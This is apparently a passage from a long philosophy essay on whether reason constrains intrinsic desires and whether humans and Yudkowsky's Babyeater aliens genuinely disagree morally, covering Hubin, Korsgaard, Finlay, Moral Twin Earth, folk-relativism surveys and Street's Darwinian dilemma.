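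Mamou himself replies that decision theory starts from a description of the options that is supposed to include everything the agent cares about. If "home", "Rome" and "mountaineering" cover everything that matters to Maurice, he is irrational. If cowardice matters to him too, the finer description is the right one and he is consistent. He can't claim that both descriptions are complete. Once the description is complete, transitivity does rule out some preferences, and decision theory doesn't have to say which description is complete.

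An experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman shows what this reply requires. Subjects chose between programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the certain option was that 400 people would die, most preferred a one-third chance that nobody would. The usual verdict is that they were inconsistent, because the two pairs of programmes have the same results. Mamou points out that this assumes the subjects cared only about how many people lived and died. Most of them would probably agree that they did, in which case a Humean can criticise them by their own standards.

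This reply works only if there are facts about what people care about beyond the choices they make. Philosophers often call someone with circular preferences a "money pump", because she would pay a dollar for each of three swaps and end up with the thing she started with. In *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, Hubin (2001) describes Arnold, a spa visitor whose behaviour looks just like a money pump's. Arnold pays a dollar to sit in the Jacuzzi, another for the sauna, another for the pool and another to return to the Jacuzzi. He isn't irrational, because he wanted a short time in each. Hubin concludes that a Humean should not define preferences as patterns of choice, since nobody could then fail to act on their preferences.

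Mamou admits that an argument against Humeans might still succeed at the earlier stage, when we decide how to describe the options. Someone might care sincerely, and for no further reason, about which season he gave up. A Humean must accept this person's circular preferences as reasonable, which Broome would regard as a serious problem. But most of us don't have such concerns, and transitivity still applies to us. The Humean position seems stronger here, because Dreier and Mamou consider only what agents do care about and don't require them to care about anything in particular.

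### Why take the means to one's ends?

Suppose the elder intends to hold the winnowing and knows that the young will escape unless someone mends the fence around the pen. Nobody else will mend it, and the elder could do so today but does not intend to. Most people would say that the elder is being irrational. The American philosopher Jean Hampton and Christine Korsgaard both asked what makes this criticism correct.

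A Humean might answer that the elder also has a general desire to take the means to its ends. Finlay (2023), in *Against All Reason?*, explains why Hampton and Korsgaard find this inadequate. Even if the elder lacked this desire, we would still think it irrational not to mend the fence. The norm "take the means to your ends" therefore seems to apply to all agents whatever they want, and Humeans say that no norm of reason does that. Hampton (1998), in *The Authority of Reason*, challenged the assumption that we can understand instrumental reasons without appealing to objective authority. If such authority is too mysterious for moral norms, it should be too mysterious for the instrumental norm as well.

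In *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard distinguishes two senses of "hypothetical imperative". "You ought to exercise" applies only to people who have made health their end. But the whole conditional, "if you will to be healthy, you ought to exercise", applies to every rational being with a body like ours, and so does the general principle behind it. She also distinguishes willing an end from merely wanting it. Wanting to be healthy may make me feel like exercising, but it gives me a reason to exercise only if I will to be healthy, and I have no reason to take the means if I have no reason to will the end. Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, concludes that there can be no requirement to take the means to our ends unless some ends are required.

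On this view, the elder has no reason to mend the fence unless it has a reason to hold the winnowing. Korsgaard also thinks that reason requires us to take the means only when both the end and the means are morally permissible. But a Humean can accept Hampton's argument without accepting Korsgaard's view. Even if the instrumental norm binds us whatever we want, it may be the only norm that does, and it doesn't determine what we should want. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* defends such a position against Korsgaard. Hampton's argument removes one reason for dismissing moral norms, that nothing could have the authority they are supposed to have, but it gives us no reason to believe in any particular moral norm.

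The instrumental norm also requires less than it appears to. Finlay imagines that the only way he can give his wife a sapphire ring is to steal one. He isn't rationally required to steal it, because he could decide not to give her one. So the norm must require us either to intend the means we believe necessary or to give up the end. The elder could satisfy it by mending the fence or by abandoning the winnowing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* similarly distinguishes whether someone ought to have an attitude from whether that attitude coheres with their other attitudes. The elder's attitudes don't cohere, but we can't infer from this which of them it ought to change.

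### Doing without the norm

Finlay thinks Humeans should deny that there is any instrumental norm of reason. He argues that a genuine norm must be possible to violate, and that nobody can violate this one. To intend an end is to be resolved on bringing it about, which includes being resolved on whatever one believes this requires. Suppose a smoker resolves never to smoke again, starting now, and lights a cigarette an hour later. Finlay can't imagine that the smoker still has his original intention. He must have given it up, or perhaps replaced it with a resolution that starts tomorrow. Finlay would likewise say that the elder doesn't really intend to hold the winnowing if it knows that this requires mending the fence and doesn't intend to mend it.

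If Finlay is right, there is no mysterious authority to explain. When we tell people what they ought to do to get what they want, we are usually informing them about means rather than passing on a command of reason. But he recognises the difficulty that people still have intentions while thinking about something else. Someone in a rage may forget an intention and fail to do what it requires. Finlay suggests, among other replies, that this is a failure of memory, or that the person doesn't really have the intention at that moment. The second suggestion seems too convenient, because it lets us deny that someone has an intention whenever it fails to have its usual effect.

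Finlay's view also removes much of the point of calling the Babyeaters instrumentally rational. If nobody can knowingly fail to intend the necessary means to an end they intend, the aliens deserve no special credit for intending those means.

Hubin defends a less drastic position. He agrees that a norm is trivial if it only requires what people would have done anyway, and he compares such a norm to the command of the king in *The Little Prince*, who consults an almanac and then orders the sun to set when it was going to. A Humean norm needn't be like this. Hubin describes Amelia, who wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother and tries to get one by avoiding arguments, when only standing up to her mother would work. A Humean can tell Amelia that she is going about it the wrong way, without judging whether she should want the relationship.

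Hubin thinks the real worry is where Amelia's reasons come from. If the means inherit their reasons from the ends, there must be some reason for the ends. Chappell makes this point by comparing a theory of only conditional reasons to an irrigation system without water. But Humeans say that reason does not judge ultimate ends. It seems to follow that nobody has a reason to do anything.

Hubin rejects the assumption that reasons must flow from ends in this way, using an example from the philosophy of law. A statute is legally valid if officials enacted it according to the rules of their legal system, and those rules may be valid because of more basic rules. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that this chain ends in a rule that is neither valid nor invalid, but is law because people accept it. Calling a law "valid" means that it satisfies the basic rule's tests. Hart compared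 asking whether the basic rule is valid to asking whether the standard metre bar in Paris is really a metre long. Hubin similarly treats Amelia's ultimate ends as brute facts about her, neither rational nor irrational. An act is rationally advisable for her if it has the right relation to those ends.

This seems to answer the charge that Humeans secretly rely on a further norm. Hubin openly accepts the drawback that calling an act rationally advisable does not endorse it. He would urge people with Nazi values to act against the reasons those values give them. We could likewise agree that it is rationally advisable for the elder to mend the fence and still hope that it doesn't.

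The same drawback makes the veto less threatening. If the Babyeaters are fully reasonable only in that their actions fit their values, it is hard to see why a moral requirement should need their acceptance. Claim 1 was attractive because a fully reasonable agent sounded like someone whose judgment we ought to respect, but Hubin's account gives us no reason to respect an agent's ultimate ends. The Humean can keep instrumental reason independent of any other standard, but the weaker the notion of reasonableness, the less plausible claim 1 is. Philosophers have raised similar doubts about coherence in general. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* reports that Joseph Raz's objections to the authority of instrumental rationality, which he called a myth, proved to be special cases of broader worries about whether we have reason to be coherent at all.

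### A belief that evidence doesn't correct

Chappell's reply about the pencil machine contains another argument that coherence isn't enough. A machine with absurd prior beliefs could follow the rules of probability and still expect, for example, the future to be unlike the past. Chappell took it as obvious that such a machine would be unreasonable.

A simple case shows why the rules of probability don't prevent this. Suppose a machine is considering two hypotheses about a lamp:

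- *Steady:* the lamp lights every time someone presses the switch.
- *Break:* the lamp lights the first ten times and stays dark the eleventh.

The machine's *prior* is how confident it is in each hypothesis before it sees any evidence. This machine thinks Break is a thousand times more likely than Steady, so its odds for Steady against Break are 1 to 1,000. Bayes' rule says that after each observation, the machine should multiply these odds by the probability of the observation if Steady is true, divided by its probability if Break is true. Both hypotheses predict with certainty that the lamp will light on each of the first ten presses, so each time the machine multiplies its odds by 1 ÷ 1, which is 1. After ten presses, the odds are

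(1 ÷ 1,000) × 1¹⁰ = 1 ÷ 1,000,

exactly what they were at the start. If these are the only hypotheses it considers, the machine is now about 99.9% sure that the lamp will stay dark next time. It has updated correctly on everything it has seen.

If the lamp lights on the eleventh press, the machine will have to give up Break. But another machine might have a separate hypothesis for every press on which the lamp could first fail. Suppose it gives a probability of 2/3 to a failure on the first press, 2/9 to a first failure on the second, 2/27 to a first failure on the third, and so on. These probabilities add up to 1, so the machine is coherent. Each time the lamp lights, the machine rules out one hypothesis, rescales the rest, and again assigns a probability of 2/3 to failure on the next press, even after a million successes. If it had given Steady any probability above zero, a long enough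 run of successes would have brought that probability close to 1. But coherence doesn't require a machine to give Steady any probability, and a coherent machine that did might still take longer than the age of the universe to assign it a high one.

Most people will agree with Chappell that something is wrong with this machine besides bad luck. If so, reasonable belief requires more than coherence. A Humean who calls the machine unreasonable can't also defend the Babyeaters by claiming that reason in general requires only coherence. He has to explain why the starting points of belief can be unreasonable but those of desire can't.

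He could refuse to criticise the machine. Some philosophers of probability hold that any coherent prior is as rational as any other. This position is consistent, and we shouldn't be surprised that evidence can't move every mind, since some possible mind will reject even a mathematical proof. But it means that someone who expects the lamp to fail after a million successes makes no error in reasoning, and few people who call the Babyeaters reasonable would want to say that.

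A better answer for the Humean is that beliefs can be true or false but desires can't, if Hume was right about passions. The machine tries to predict whether the lamp will light. When it expects the lamp to stay dark and the lamp lights yet again, the machine is wrong by its own standard. But when the Babyeater elder gets its winnowing, it finds it as good as it hoped and learns nothing that counts against wanting another. On this account, we criticise strange priors because they tend to produce false beliefs, and desires can't have a corresponding fault.

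This is the strongest disanalogy, but it doesn't fully explain what is wrong with the machine. If the lamp does break on the eleventh press, the first machine's prediction was correct, but its confidence was just as unreasonable, because nothing it had seen supported it. So the fault can't simply be that it believed something false. The Humean may reply that such priors would mislead the machine in most of the situations it is likely to face. But to say which situations are likely, he needs a prior of his own, which the machine doesn't share. He has to claim that some starting points are more reasonable than others, without a proof the machine would accept, and he objected when Chappell made the same claim about desires.

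So a person can consistently criticise the prior without criticising any desire, but only if they hold that there are facts for beliefs to get right and none for intrinsic desires. Chappell and Parfit deny this, since they think a desire can be for something not worth wanting. The lamp example doesn't settle that dispute. Two people with different priors are making predictions about the same lamp, and the eleventh press will show that one of them was wrong. The winnowing would be like the lamp only if humans and Babyeaters were making judgments about the same thing when we call it bad and they call it good.

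## Whether humans and aliens really disagree

When a Babyeater says something that the translation software renders as "eating babies is good" and a human replies that eating babies is wrong, they seem to contradict each other. Yudkowsky thinks they don't really disagree, because the alien's word and ours refer to different standards. They are like an English fan who says that footballers mostly kick the ball and an American fan who says that they mostly carry or throw it, when the two fans mean different games. Chappell thinks the human and the alien could be giving opposite answers to the same question, in which case at least one of them has a false belief.

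### Bob and Jane

In the 2011 discussion, Chappell argued from the example of two humans, Bob, who opposes abortion, and Jane, who supports it. No further information would change either one's mind. Chappell thinks they plainly disagree. Yet if each uses "wrong" to refer to the standard that their own deepest values select, both of their claims may be true.

He had raised the same objection in 2008, with a woman named Sally in Jane's place. Yudkowsky replied that two people disagree only if they are talking about the same subject and one of them could be wrong about it. He thought human moral disputes usually meet both conditions. Bob can be wrong about what his own standard implies. He may wrongly believe that a fetus is aware of the outside world, or his idea of a person may depend on a confusion about consciousness. His religious upbringing may still sway him even though he has decided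 that it shouldn't. Sally can point out any of these mistakes.

Yudkowsky also imagined how Bob and Sally would describe their quarrel if they were unrealistically sophisticated. Each believes that most humans would come to share his or her view after learning the same facts and hearing the same arguments. Neither can prove this, but they agree to assume they are asking the same question until they have evidence that they aren't. If their deepest standards gave different answers, they would have been wrong to think they disagreed.

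Yudkowsky thought it extreme to conclude that there is nothing to argue about with a fellow human. He thought that even a psychopath shares a standard with the rest of us if, once fully informed, the psychopath would take a pill that made him care about other people. Yudkowsky reserved that conclusion for beings such as a machine that wants only to make paperclips. The Babyeaters resemble the machine by this test, since no argument would make them want a pill that ended their love of the winnowing.

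People often refuse to change their minds for bad reasons, so even if no information would change Bob's mind, he may still be wrong by a standard he shares with Jane. To challenge this reply, Chappell needs a Bob and a Jane who have worked out everything their values imply and still differ. He thought that such people could still disagree, because someone can share our concept of morality while differing fundamentally from us about what is moral. On his view, we use the concept to try to match a standard outside ourselves. Another participant asked how a dispute that nothing could resolve, even in principle, differs from two people talking past each other.

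The football fans stop arguing once they have explained their words, but Bob and Jane would probably go on arguing about abortion even if each accepted that the other was reporting their own values correctly. This difference counts in Chappell's favour, but Yudkowsky can explain it too. Bob and Jane want different laws, and people with opposed aims can argue indefinitely even if neither has a false belief.

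### Conflict of belief and conflict of attitude

Charles Stevenson distinguished two kinds of disagreement. People have a conflict of *belief* when their beliefs can't all be true, as when one traveller thinks the last train has left and another thinks it hasn't. They have a conflict of *attitude* when what they want can't all happen. Two passengers may agree about the temperature of the carriage and every other fact, while one wants the window open and the other wants it shut.

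Any of the views considered so far can allow that humans and Babyeaters have a conflict of attitude, since we want the children to live and the aliens want to eat them. Chappell granted that Yudkowsky could say this much. His complaint was that the theory leaves no room for a conflict between their moral judgments, and on this the views differ:

- Chappell and Parfit hold that the beliefs conflict. If the human is right that there is decisive reason not to want the winnowing, the alien is wrong.
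- Kantians agree, and add that the alien's own commitments show its belief to be false.
- Error theorists can also say that the beliefs conflict, but they think that both are false. Two people who argue about whether the ghost in the attic is a man or a woman are in the same position.
- Yudkowsky finds no conflict of belief, because each species would accept what the other said if the software translated it properly.
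- On Street's theory, it depends on whose reasons they are discussing. A human who says that the alien parent has a reason to spare its child contradicts a parent who denies it, and the human is probably wrong. But "I have reason to stop you" and "I have reason to go on" can both be true.

Expressivists explain moral disagreement first as a conflict of attitudes, and then use this to justify talk of conflicting beliefs. But disagreement takes more than opposed aims, since farmers and locusts want the same wheat and nobody thinks they disagree. Gibbard's theory of plans handles this case better. The human plans to spare the child if in the parent's position, while the alien plans to eat it, and these plans conflict even if the two never meet. Farmers and locusts don't disagree in this way because a locust has no plan for what to do in a farmer's position.

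Chappell can exclude the locusts as well. He doesn't think that every intelligent agent has the concept of a reason, so he can agree with Yudkowsky that a paperclip machine and a pencil machine may have nothing to disagree about. But the Babyeaters seem to have the concept, since they condemn leniency as treason and accept that a large group can make a reasonable mistake.

Yudkowsky would say this resemblance isn't enough. He argued that two agents can't disagree about which standard *should* direct their actions unless they already mean the same thing by "should". He also thought that if we remove every particular standard from the word's meaning, nothing remains for them to disagree about. Chappell thinks the concept of a normative reason remains.

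### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a thought experiment in the early 1990s to show that theories like Yudkowsky's misdescribe such cases. They adapted it from Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, an imaginary planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. When people there say "water is not H₂O", they don't contradict us, because their word refers to XYZ and ours refers to H₂O.

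Some naturalists have hoped that moral words refer to things in the same way. Richard Boyd suggested that a word such as "good" refers to whatever natural property causally regulates our use of it, meaning roughly that the property tends, over time, to make what we say with the word approximately true of it. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), a short piece by Chappell, explains how Horgan and Timmons argue against such theories:

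1. Suppose that the property of producing the most happiness regulates our practices of praise and blame. On the naturalist's theory, "right" then refers to that property.
2. Imagine a planet much like ours, Moral Twin Earth, where a different property regulates praise and blame. There, it is conforming to Kant's categorical imperative.
3. On the same theory, "right" refers to that other property when people on Moral Twin Earth use it.
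4. So when we say that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness and they deny it, both sides speak truly about different subjects.
5. But they seem to be answering the same moral question as we are, and to be giving a different answer. So the theory is wrong.

Hardly anyone feels that the two planets disagree about water, but Chappell thinks we do feel that they disagree about what is "right", and this suggests that moral words don't work the way "water" does. Horgan and Timmons believe they could construct a similar planet for any account a naturalist might give of how moral words get their reference.

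Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, imagined that all humans who reflected ideally well would converge on a moral theory about consequences, and all Martians on one about duties. If moral words refer to whatever the speaker's own species would converge on, humans and Martians can't translate each other's moral words. Horgan and Timmons called this view of moral words chauvinistic, because it builds the standards that humans happen to have into the meaning of the words. They thought that if the two species learned each other's languages and began to trade and live together, humans and Martians would surely translate the words and argue about morality.

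Yudkowsky's theory came later than the one Horgan and Timmons were attacking, but it is close to it, since his "right" also refers to what human values would be after full reflection. They would expect any competent translator to translate the alien word as "good", as the software in the story does.

Horgan and Timmons also thought the problem was likely to arise among humans. Putnam had described his disagreement with a colleague, whom they identify as Robert Nozick, who thought that all government spending on welfare, including public schools, was morally impermissible. Both men were expert philosophers who had thought hard about their principles. If more reflection would not bring them to agree, the theory implies that they meant different things by "impermissible" and had never disagreed about what was impermissible. Putnam and Nozick are a real case like that of Bob and Jane, and it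 is hard to believe that neither was denying what the other said.

The Babyeaters are a less clear case than the Martians, whose institutions Horgan and Timmons made much like ours. The Babyeaters' word for "good" means to eat children, which makes it look more like "kosher". Someone who isn't Jewish can agree with a rabbi about which foods are kosher and still eat pork, so their beliefs don't conflict. But the Babyeaters use their word to decide what to do and whom to punish, as we do with "good". Whether to translate it as "good" depends on which similarity matters more, and the story doesn't settle this.

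Merli, in *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002), argues that Horgan and Timmons leave too much out of their example and that it loses its intuitive force once we fill in the details. He also proposes combining naturalism about moral judgments with expressivism about the last "ought" before action. If Yudkowsky adopted this proposal, he could say that a human and an alien agree about what is right and what is babyeating, but still conflict over what to do in the end. Chappell would presumably answer that he had been asking this final question all along.

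Chappell also discusses a reply he traces to Merli. It holds that moral words refer to what speakers would accept under ideal conditions, and that all possible agents would accept the same things under those conditions. Chappell objects that if the ideal conditions require only coherence and reflection, different agents will reach different moral views, as Smith eventually conceded. If they also require agents to respond to the right considerations, he thinks the naturalist must explain what makes one coherent view right and the other wrong. The two planets have equally coherent moralities, and Chappell sees no natural fact that could favour either.

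Other philosophers are willing to accept that people on the two planets don't disagree, and Rubin examines their position in *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth*. Accepting this could also help answer a sceptic, who may argue that if several people hold incompatible moral views and nobody has special evidence, each has little chance of being right. Dogramaci resists such arguments in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?* by questioning whether rival moral communities really disagree. *Moral Kombat* defends analytic naturalists, who think that moral claims mean the same as some claims about the natural world, and argues that disagreement between communities poses no special problem for them.

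David Plunkett and Tim Sundell suggest a compromise: people who mean different things by a word can still disagree about how to use it. Members of a council that funds sports clubs may argue about whether chess is a sport, even if they already know everything about chess, because the chess club's funding depends on the answer. Humans and Babyeaters might similarly be arguing about which standard should have the role that "good" has in people's lives. That is a real dispute, but Yudkowsky would ask what "should" means in it.

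Chappell thinks that humans and aliens share a concept because they both aim at a standard that neither of them made. But two pilgrims who both set out for "the holy city" may be going to different cities. A realist like Chappell therefore also has to explain why the alien's word would refer to the same standard as ours if the alien is wrong about nearly everything that meets it. So even if Moral Twin Earth succeeds against naturalists, it gives no reason to prefer his view to expressivism, which can explain the disagreement without there being anything that both words refer to.

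### Asking people about aliens

The argument relies on a feeling that the inhabitants of the two planets disagree. Horgan and Timmons treat such feelings as empirical evidence about what words mean, much as linguists use speakers' sense of which sentences are grammatical. Philosophers have long assumed that ordinary people think moral questions have a single correct answer, and early experiments seemed to confirm it. But those experiments mostly asked about disagreements between people from the same society. Harman did ask his students about Martians, but he did so informally and pressed them on their answers.

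Sarkissian, Park and colleagues (2011), in *Folk Moral Relativism*, asked 223 students at Baruch College in New York about a man who kills his youngest child because he finds the child extremely unattractive. In each version, one of their classmates thinks this is wrong and somebody else thinks it is permissible. The dissenter was either Sam, an ordinary student at their college; a member of the Mamilons, an isolated warrior tribe in the Amazon; or an alien called a Pentar. Pentars don't care about friendship or love, and their main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. The students rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that at least one of the two judges must be wrong. They also rated a case in which a man stabs a passer-by to test a new knife, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

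| Participants | Fellow student | Member of the tribe | Alien |
|---|---|---|---|
| 223 students in New York (Sarkissian and colleagues) | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 61 students in Charleston, who saw all three dissenters (Sarkissian and colleagues) | 5.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 615 American adults (Sousa and colleagues) | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.3 |

In all three samples, agreement fell as the dissenter became stranger. In the two student samples, the average for the alien was below the midpoint of the scale. The standard deviation was about two points in each group, so the students disagreed a good deal among themselves even when the average was near the middle.

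The researchers repeated the study with 151 students in Singapore because the American students might just have thought it impolite to condemn other cultures. They found the same but weaker pattern. The identity of the dissenter accounted for about 4% of the variation in the students' answers, compared with 16% in New York, and the result was borderline statistically significant.

The Charleston students in the table read about all three dissenters. People who notice that they are judging like cases differently often correct themselves, but these students kept giving different answers, so they seem to have thought the differences were justified. In another study, with 118 students, the researchers varied whether the killer and the stabber were American or Algerian. This made no overall difference, but the dissenter's identity still mattered. Harman's theory makes "ought" depend on the reasons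 of the person who acts, but these students seemed to care more about who was judging.

The participants were not relativists about everything, either. Average agreement that someone must be mistaken was 3.3 when a Mamilon doubted that robbing the Red Cross to pay for a holiday was wrong, but 5.5 when a Mamilon thought that pasta grows on trees or that Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter.

In the last study, some participants rated whether at least one judge's belief must be *incorrect*, and others rated whether at least one judge must lack a *good reason* for their belief. In the moral cases, average agreement was 2.9 for incorrectness and 4.4 for lacking a good reason. Foot thought that we can convict an immoral person of villainy without convicting him of irrationality. These participants leaned slightly the other way, finding fault with someone's reasons while allowing that neither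 belief need be false. But having a good reason to believe that an act is permissible differs from having a good reason to do it.

Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, suspected that participants had imagined the classmate and the Mamilon judging different acts. A participant might assume, for example, that the Mamilon thought the victim had agreed to be stabbed in a ritual. That participant could think the Mamilon was right about the ritual and the classmate was right about the assault without being a relativist.

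The researchers repeated the experiment with 615 adults and found the same decline. They also asked whether people had assumed that the dissenter understood the victim's aversion to being harmed. On a 7-point scale, average agreement was 5.7 for the American, 4.5 for the Mamilon and 3.4 for the alien. People who assumed more understanding were also more likely to say that someone must be mistaken, but this explains only part of the decline. Agreement that someone must be mistaken was 1.5 points lower for the alien than for the American, and still 1.1 points lower after the researchers allowed for this assumption and a similar one about whether the dissenter knew that Americans think such acts wrong. Even without this correction, average agreement for the alien was above the midpoint, so this larger sample did not lean towards relativism in any of the three cases.

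In their second study, with 244 adults, the researchers specified that the child was healthy and that the passer-by was innocent and unwilling. Participants now chose among three answers: only the American who condemned the act was correct, both judges were correct, or there was no truth of the matter. When the dissenter was another American, 82% said that only the condemning judge was correct, compared with 74% for the Mamilon and 53% for the alien. The alien in this version felt no love, friendship, pleasure or pain, and some participants wrote that such a creature could not tell right from wrong.

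In the third study, the researchers gave 238 adults only the stabbing case and varied the alien's mind. When the alien had feelings like ours and understood that humans don't want to be stabbed because it hurts, 74% said that only the human was correct. When it understood this but had no such feelings, 70% did. When it had neither, 48% did. The comparison is imperfect, because the aliens who understood also said that the act was not wrong even if it caused an innocent person pain, which may have made them seem more callous. Still, it suggests that many people had excused the Pentar for its ignorance. The Babyeaters don't have that excuse, because they know friendship and their children tell them what they think of being eaten.

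The closest match to the winnowing comes from two final studies, which had no aliens. In one version, parents among the Mamilons commonly kill healthy children they find unattractive and see nothing wrong with it, but an outsider judges it wrong. In one study of 204 people, 88% of those who read this version agreed with the outsider. In the other, of 254 people, the outsider called the killing inherently wrong, whatever the prevailing cultural norms, and 92% agreed. When the child instead had a deadly and contagious disease, agreement was 58% in the smaller study and 37% in the larger one. Sousa and colleagues conclude that people regard a harmful act as objectively wrong when they see it as unjust. On that account, people might judge the early Babyeaters, who had too little food, more leniently than their descendants, who have no need to kill anyone.

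### What such surveys can show

People's answers about whether morality is objective depend heavily on how researchers ask. In *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, Pölzler and Wright (2019) report that 92% of answers about concrete cases in one of their own studies went against objectivism. Participants chose among several theories of morality, and Pölzler and Wright admit that offering more non-objectivist options than objectivist ones may have inflated the figure. Their review also describes studies in which the same people treat some moral claims as objective but not others. Participants in an earlier experiment mostly treated the wrongness of robbing a bank as objective, but not the permissibility of research on embryonic stem cells.

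Pölzler and Wright doubt that most of these studies measure what philosophers mean by objectivity. Some participants may have no view on such an abstract question and give whatever answer seems most sensible. Others may answer a different question, so a person who ticks "only Sam is correct" may just be saying that stabbing people is wrong. The word "correct" need not mean "corresponds to a moral fact", since people also use it to repeat a judgment they already hold. An expressivist such as Blackburn would say that the human is correct and the alien isn't. Sousa and colleagues accept that their results don't show whether people believe in moral facts outside the mind or simply find it absurd to deny that injustice is wrong.

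The experiments are also of limited use in the dispute with Yudkowsky because they report the alien's opinion in English, using our words "wrong" and "permissible". Participants never have to decide how to translate the alien's own words. Yudkowsky can agree that an alien is mistaken if it denies that stabbing is wrong in *our* sense of the word, but he doubts that the Babyeaters ever say that. To test this, researchers would have to describe what an alien species applies a word to and how it uses the word to praise and punish, then ask people whether to translate it as "good".

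Better surveys could help settle what our moral concepts are like. Chappell's claim that our concept of morality allows for fundamental disagreement is partly a claim about how competent speakers use words. Suppose the case were fully explained to people and they reflected on it carefully. Yudkowsky's account of the ordinary meaning of "right" would be hard to defend if most of them translated the alien word as "good" and said that the alien was mistaken, and Chappell's would be if most compared the word to "kosher". Moral language may also not be uniform. Pölzler and Wright suspect that claims about murder may purport to state objective facts while claims about smoking in public places do not.

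No survey could show whether there are objective moral truths. Error theorists expect people to talk as if there were, since they think people ordinarily make that mistake. Some realists argue that we should believe in objective morality unless we find a reason not to, because it seems true to us. Pölzler and Wright consider such arguments shaky, and research on what makes morality seem objective doesn't strengthen them. Experiments have found that people give more objectivist answers when they want to punish the offender or when researchers lead them to think that most others share their opinion. People who argue to win also give more objectivist answers than people who argue to learn, which fits the LessWrong commenter's suspicion that belief in universal morality is useful in arguments.

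None of this refutes objectivism either. Murder might be objectively wrong even though a desire to punish murderers would be a poor reason to think so. Wide agreement may also be better evidence of objectivity than it seems. Ayars and Nichols, whose work Pölzler and Wright discuss, argue that how many people accept a moral claim bears on whether it is objective.

In their third study, Sousa and colleagues also asked participants whether they themselves thought the stabbing was wrong. At least 95% said yes, whatever the alien was like. In the group whose alien neither felt nor understood pain, 96% thought the stabbing was wrong, but only 48% said that the human alone was correct. Close to half of that group must therefore have condemned the act without saying that the alien was simply mistaken. They evidently didn't think the alien had to agree for the act to be wrong.

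## How we could know that the aliens are the ones in error

If humans and Babyeaters do disagree about the winnowing, and some intrinsic desires are contrary to reason, then at least one side is mistaken. Chappell thinks it is the aliens. But a Babyeater philosopher could argue in the same way that humans are unreasonable to want children to escape the winnowing, that nothing about that outcome is desirable in itself, and that a human who can't make sense of this may have fallen victim to scientism. The story's Superhappies, who also judge humans, could say the same. This symmetry objection challenges Chappell's entitlement to think that the aliens are the mistaken ones. It doesn't show that he is wrong, since one of two people who make the same argument may be right.

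The Babyeaters judge strangers by their own standards. In *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the first chapter of Yudkowsky's story, their opening message to the human ship says, "You have not kicked us, therefore you eat babies". The humans had behaved decently, so the aliens assumed they were decent in other ways too. Chappell (2012), in *Knowing What Matters*, recommends that we do much the same. If an unfamiliar species seems sympathetic and altruistic, we may be fairly confident that it is morally on the right track, and if it enjoys gratuitous torture, we will judge it abhorrent.

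### Darwin's hive-bees

Darwin made an early version of this objection in *Descent of Man*. He argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once it became about as intelligent as a human. After giving in to a brief impulse such as hunger, it would remember neglecting its more lasting social instincts and feel troubled. But he thought its conscience could differ from ours. If humans grew up in exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would strive to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

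The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied in 1872 that a superior bee would surely aspire to a milder way of controlling the population. Darwin doubted it, because many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing infant girls. The Babyeaters are the kind of superior bee Sidgwick imagined, and they rejected the milder solution. Yudkowsky invented them, so they aren't evidence of what real bees would do, but they suggest a gap in Sidgwick's reply, because intelligence helps someone find a milder method only if they want one.

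Another critic, Frances Power Cobbe, feared that general acceptance of Darwin's theory would destroy human virtue. Darwin hoped that few people's belief in virtue was so fragile. He had explained how a bee might come to feel that killing her daughters was right, but this leaves open whether she would be correct. A sceptic needs a further argument to get from the origin of a moral belief to doubts about its truth.

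### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, provides such an argument. Her target is realism about value, which she defines as the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including our desires and our considered judgments. She grants that her evolutionary claims are partly speculative. If they are roughly right, the argument goes as follows:

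1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value.
2. Realists must say either that this influence had no relation to the independent truths about value or that it had some relation to them.
3. If it had no relation to them, most of our value judgments are probably false, unless we have been extraordinarily lucky.
4. If it had some relation to them, selection must have favoured ancestors who could grasp those truths, and this is a poor scientific explanation.
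5. So realists cannot give a satisfactory account of how selection and truth are related.

Street thinks that selection mostly influenced our considered judgments indirectly, by shaping the unreflective tendencies they grew out of, such as a chimpanzee's sense that a threat to its young calls for protection. If we had evolved to be more like lions, males might often have felt required to kill young they hadn't fathered, and the mothers might not have held it against them. Our ethics would then presumably be very different.

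The third step is the first horn of the dilemma. Street compares a realist who accepts this horn to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. Street argues that reflection cannot correct the course, because we can test a value judgment only against other value judgments, and selection has influenced those too.

The fourth step is the second horn. On what Street calls the *tracking account*, judging that one should care for one's children helped our ancestors to reproduce because the judgment was true and grasping such truths was an advantage. She prefers the *adaptive link account*, on which parents who made this judgment looked after their children and so left more offspring, whether or not it was true. This account assumes less and is clearer. It is easy to see why failing to notice a predator would hurt an animal's chances of reproducing, but not why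 failing to notice a moral truth would. The account also explains some judgments that many of us now reject, such as those behind the deep human tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of one's own group.

Street's dilemma applies to the Babyeaters as easily as to us:

| | Human lineage | Babyeater lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Few young, who need years of care | Hundreds of young in a shared pen, with too little food |
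| Behaviour that left more descendants | Protecting one's children | Culling the young and punishing lenient parents |
| Resulting judgment | Parents should protect their children | Parents should eat most of their children |
| If selection had no relation to moral truth | The judgment could be true only by luck | The judgment could be true only by luck |
| If selection tracked moral truth | Protecting children paid because people saw that it was right | Eating children paid because the aliens saw that it was right |

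The tracking account looks worse when applied to both humans and the aliens than when applied to humans alone. The adaptive link account explains both lineages in the same way. A realist who prefers the tracking account has to say that selection led one lineage to the moral truth but not the other, and explain why without simply pointing out that we turned out to be right.

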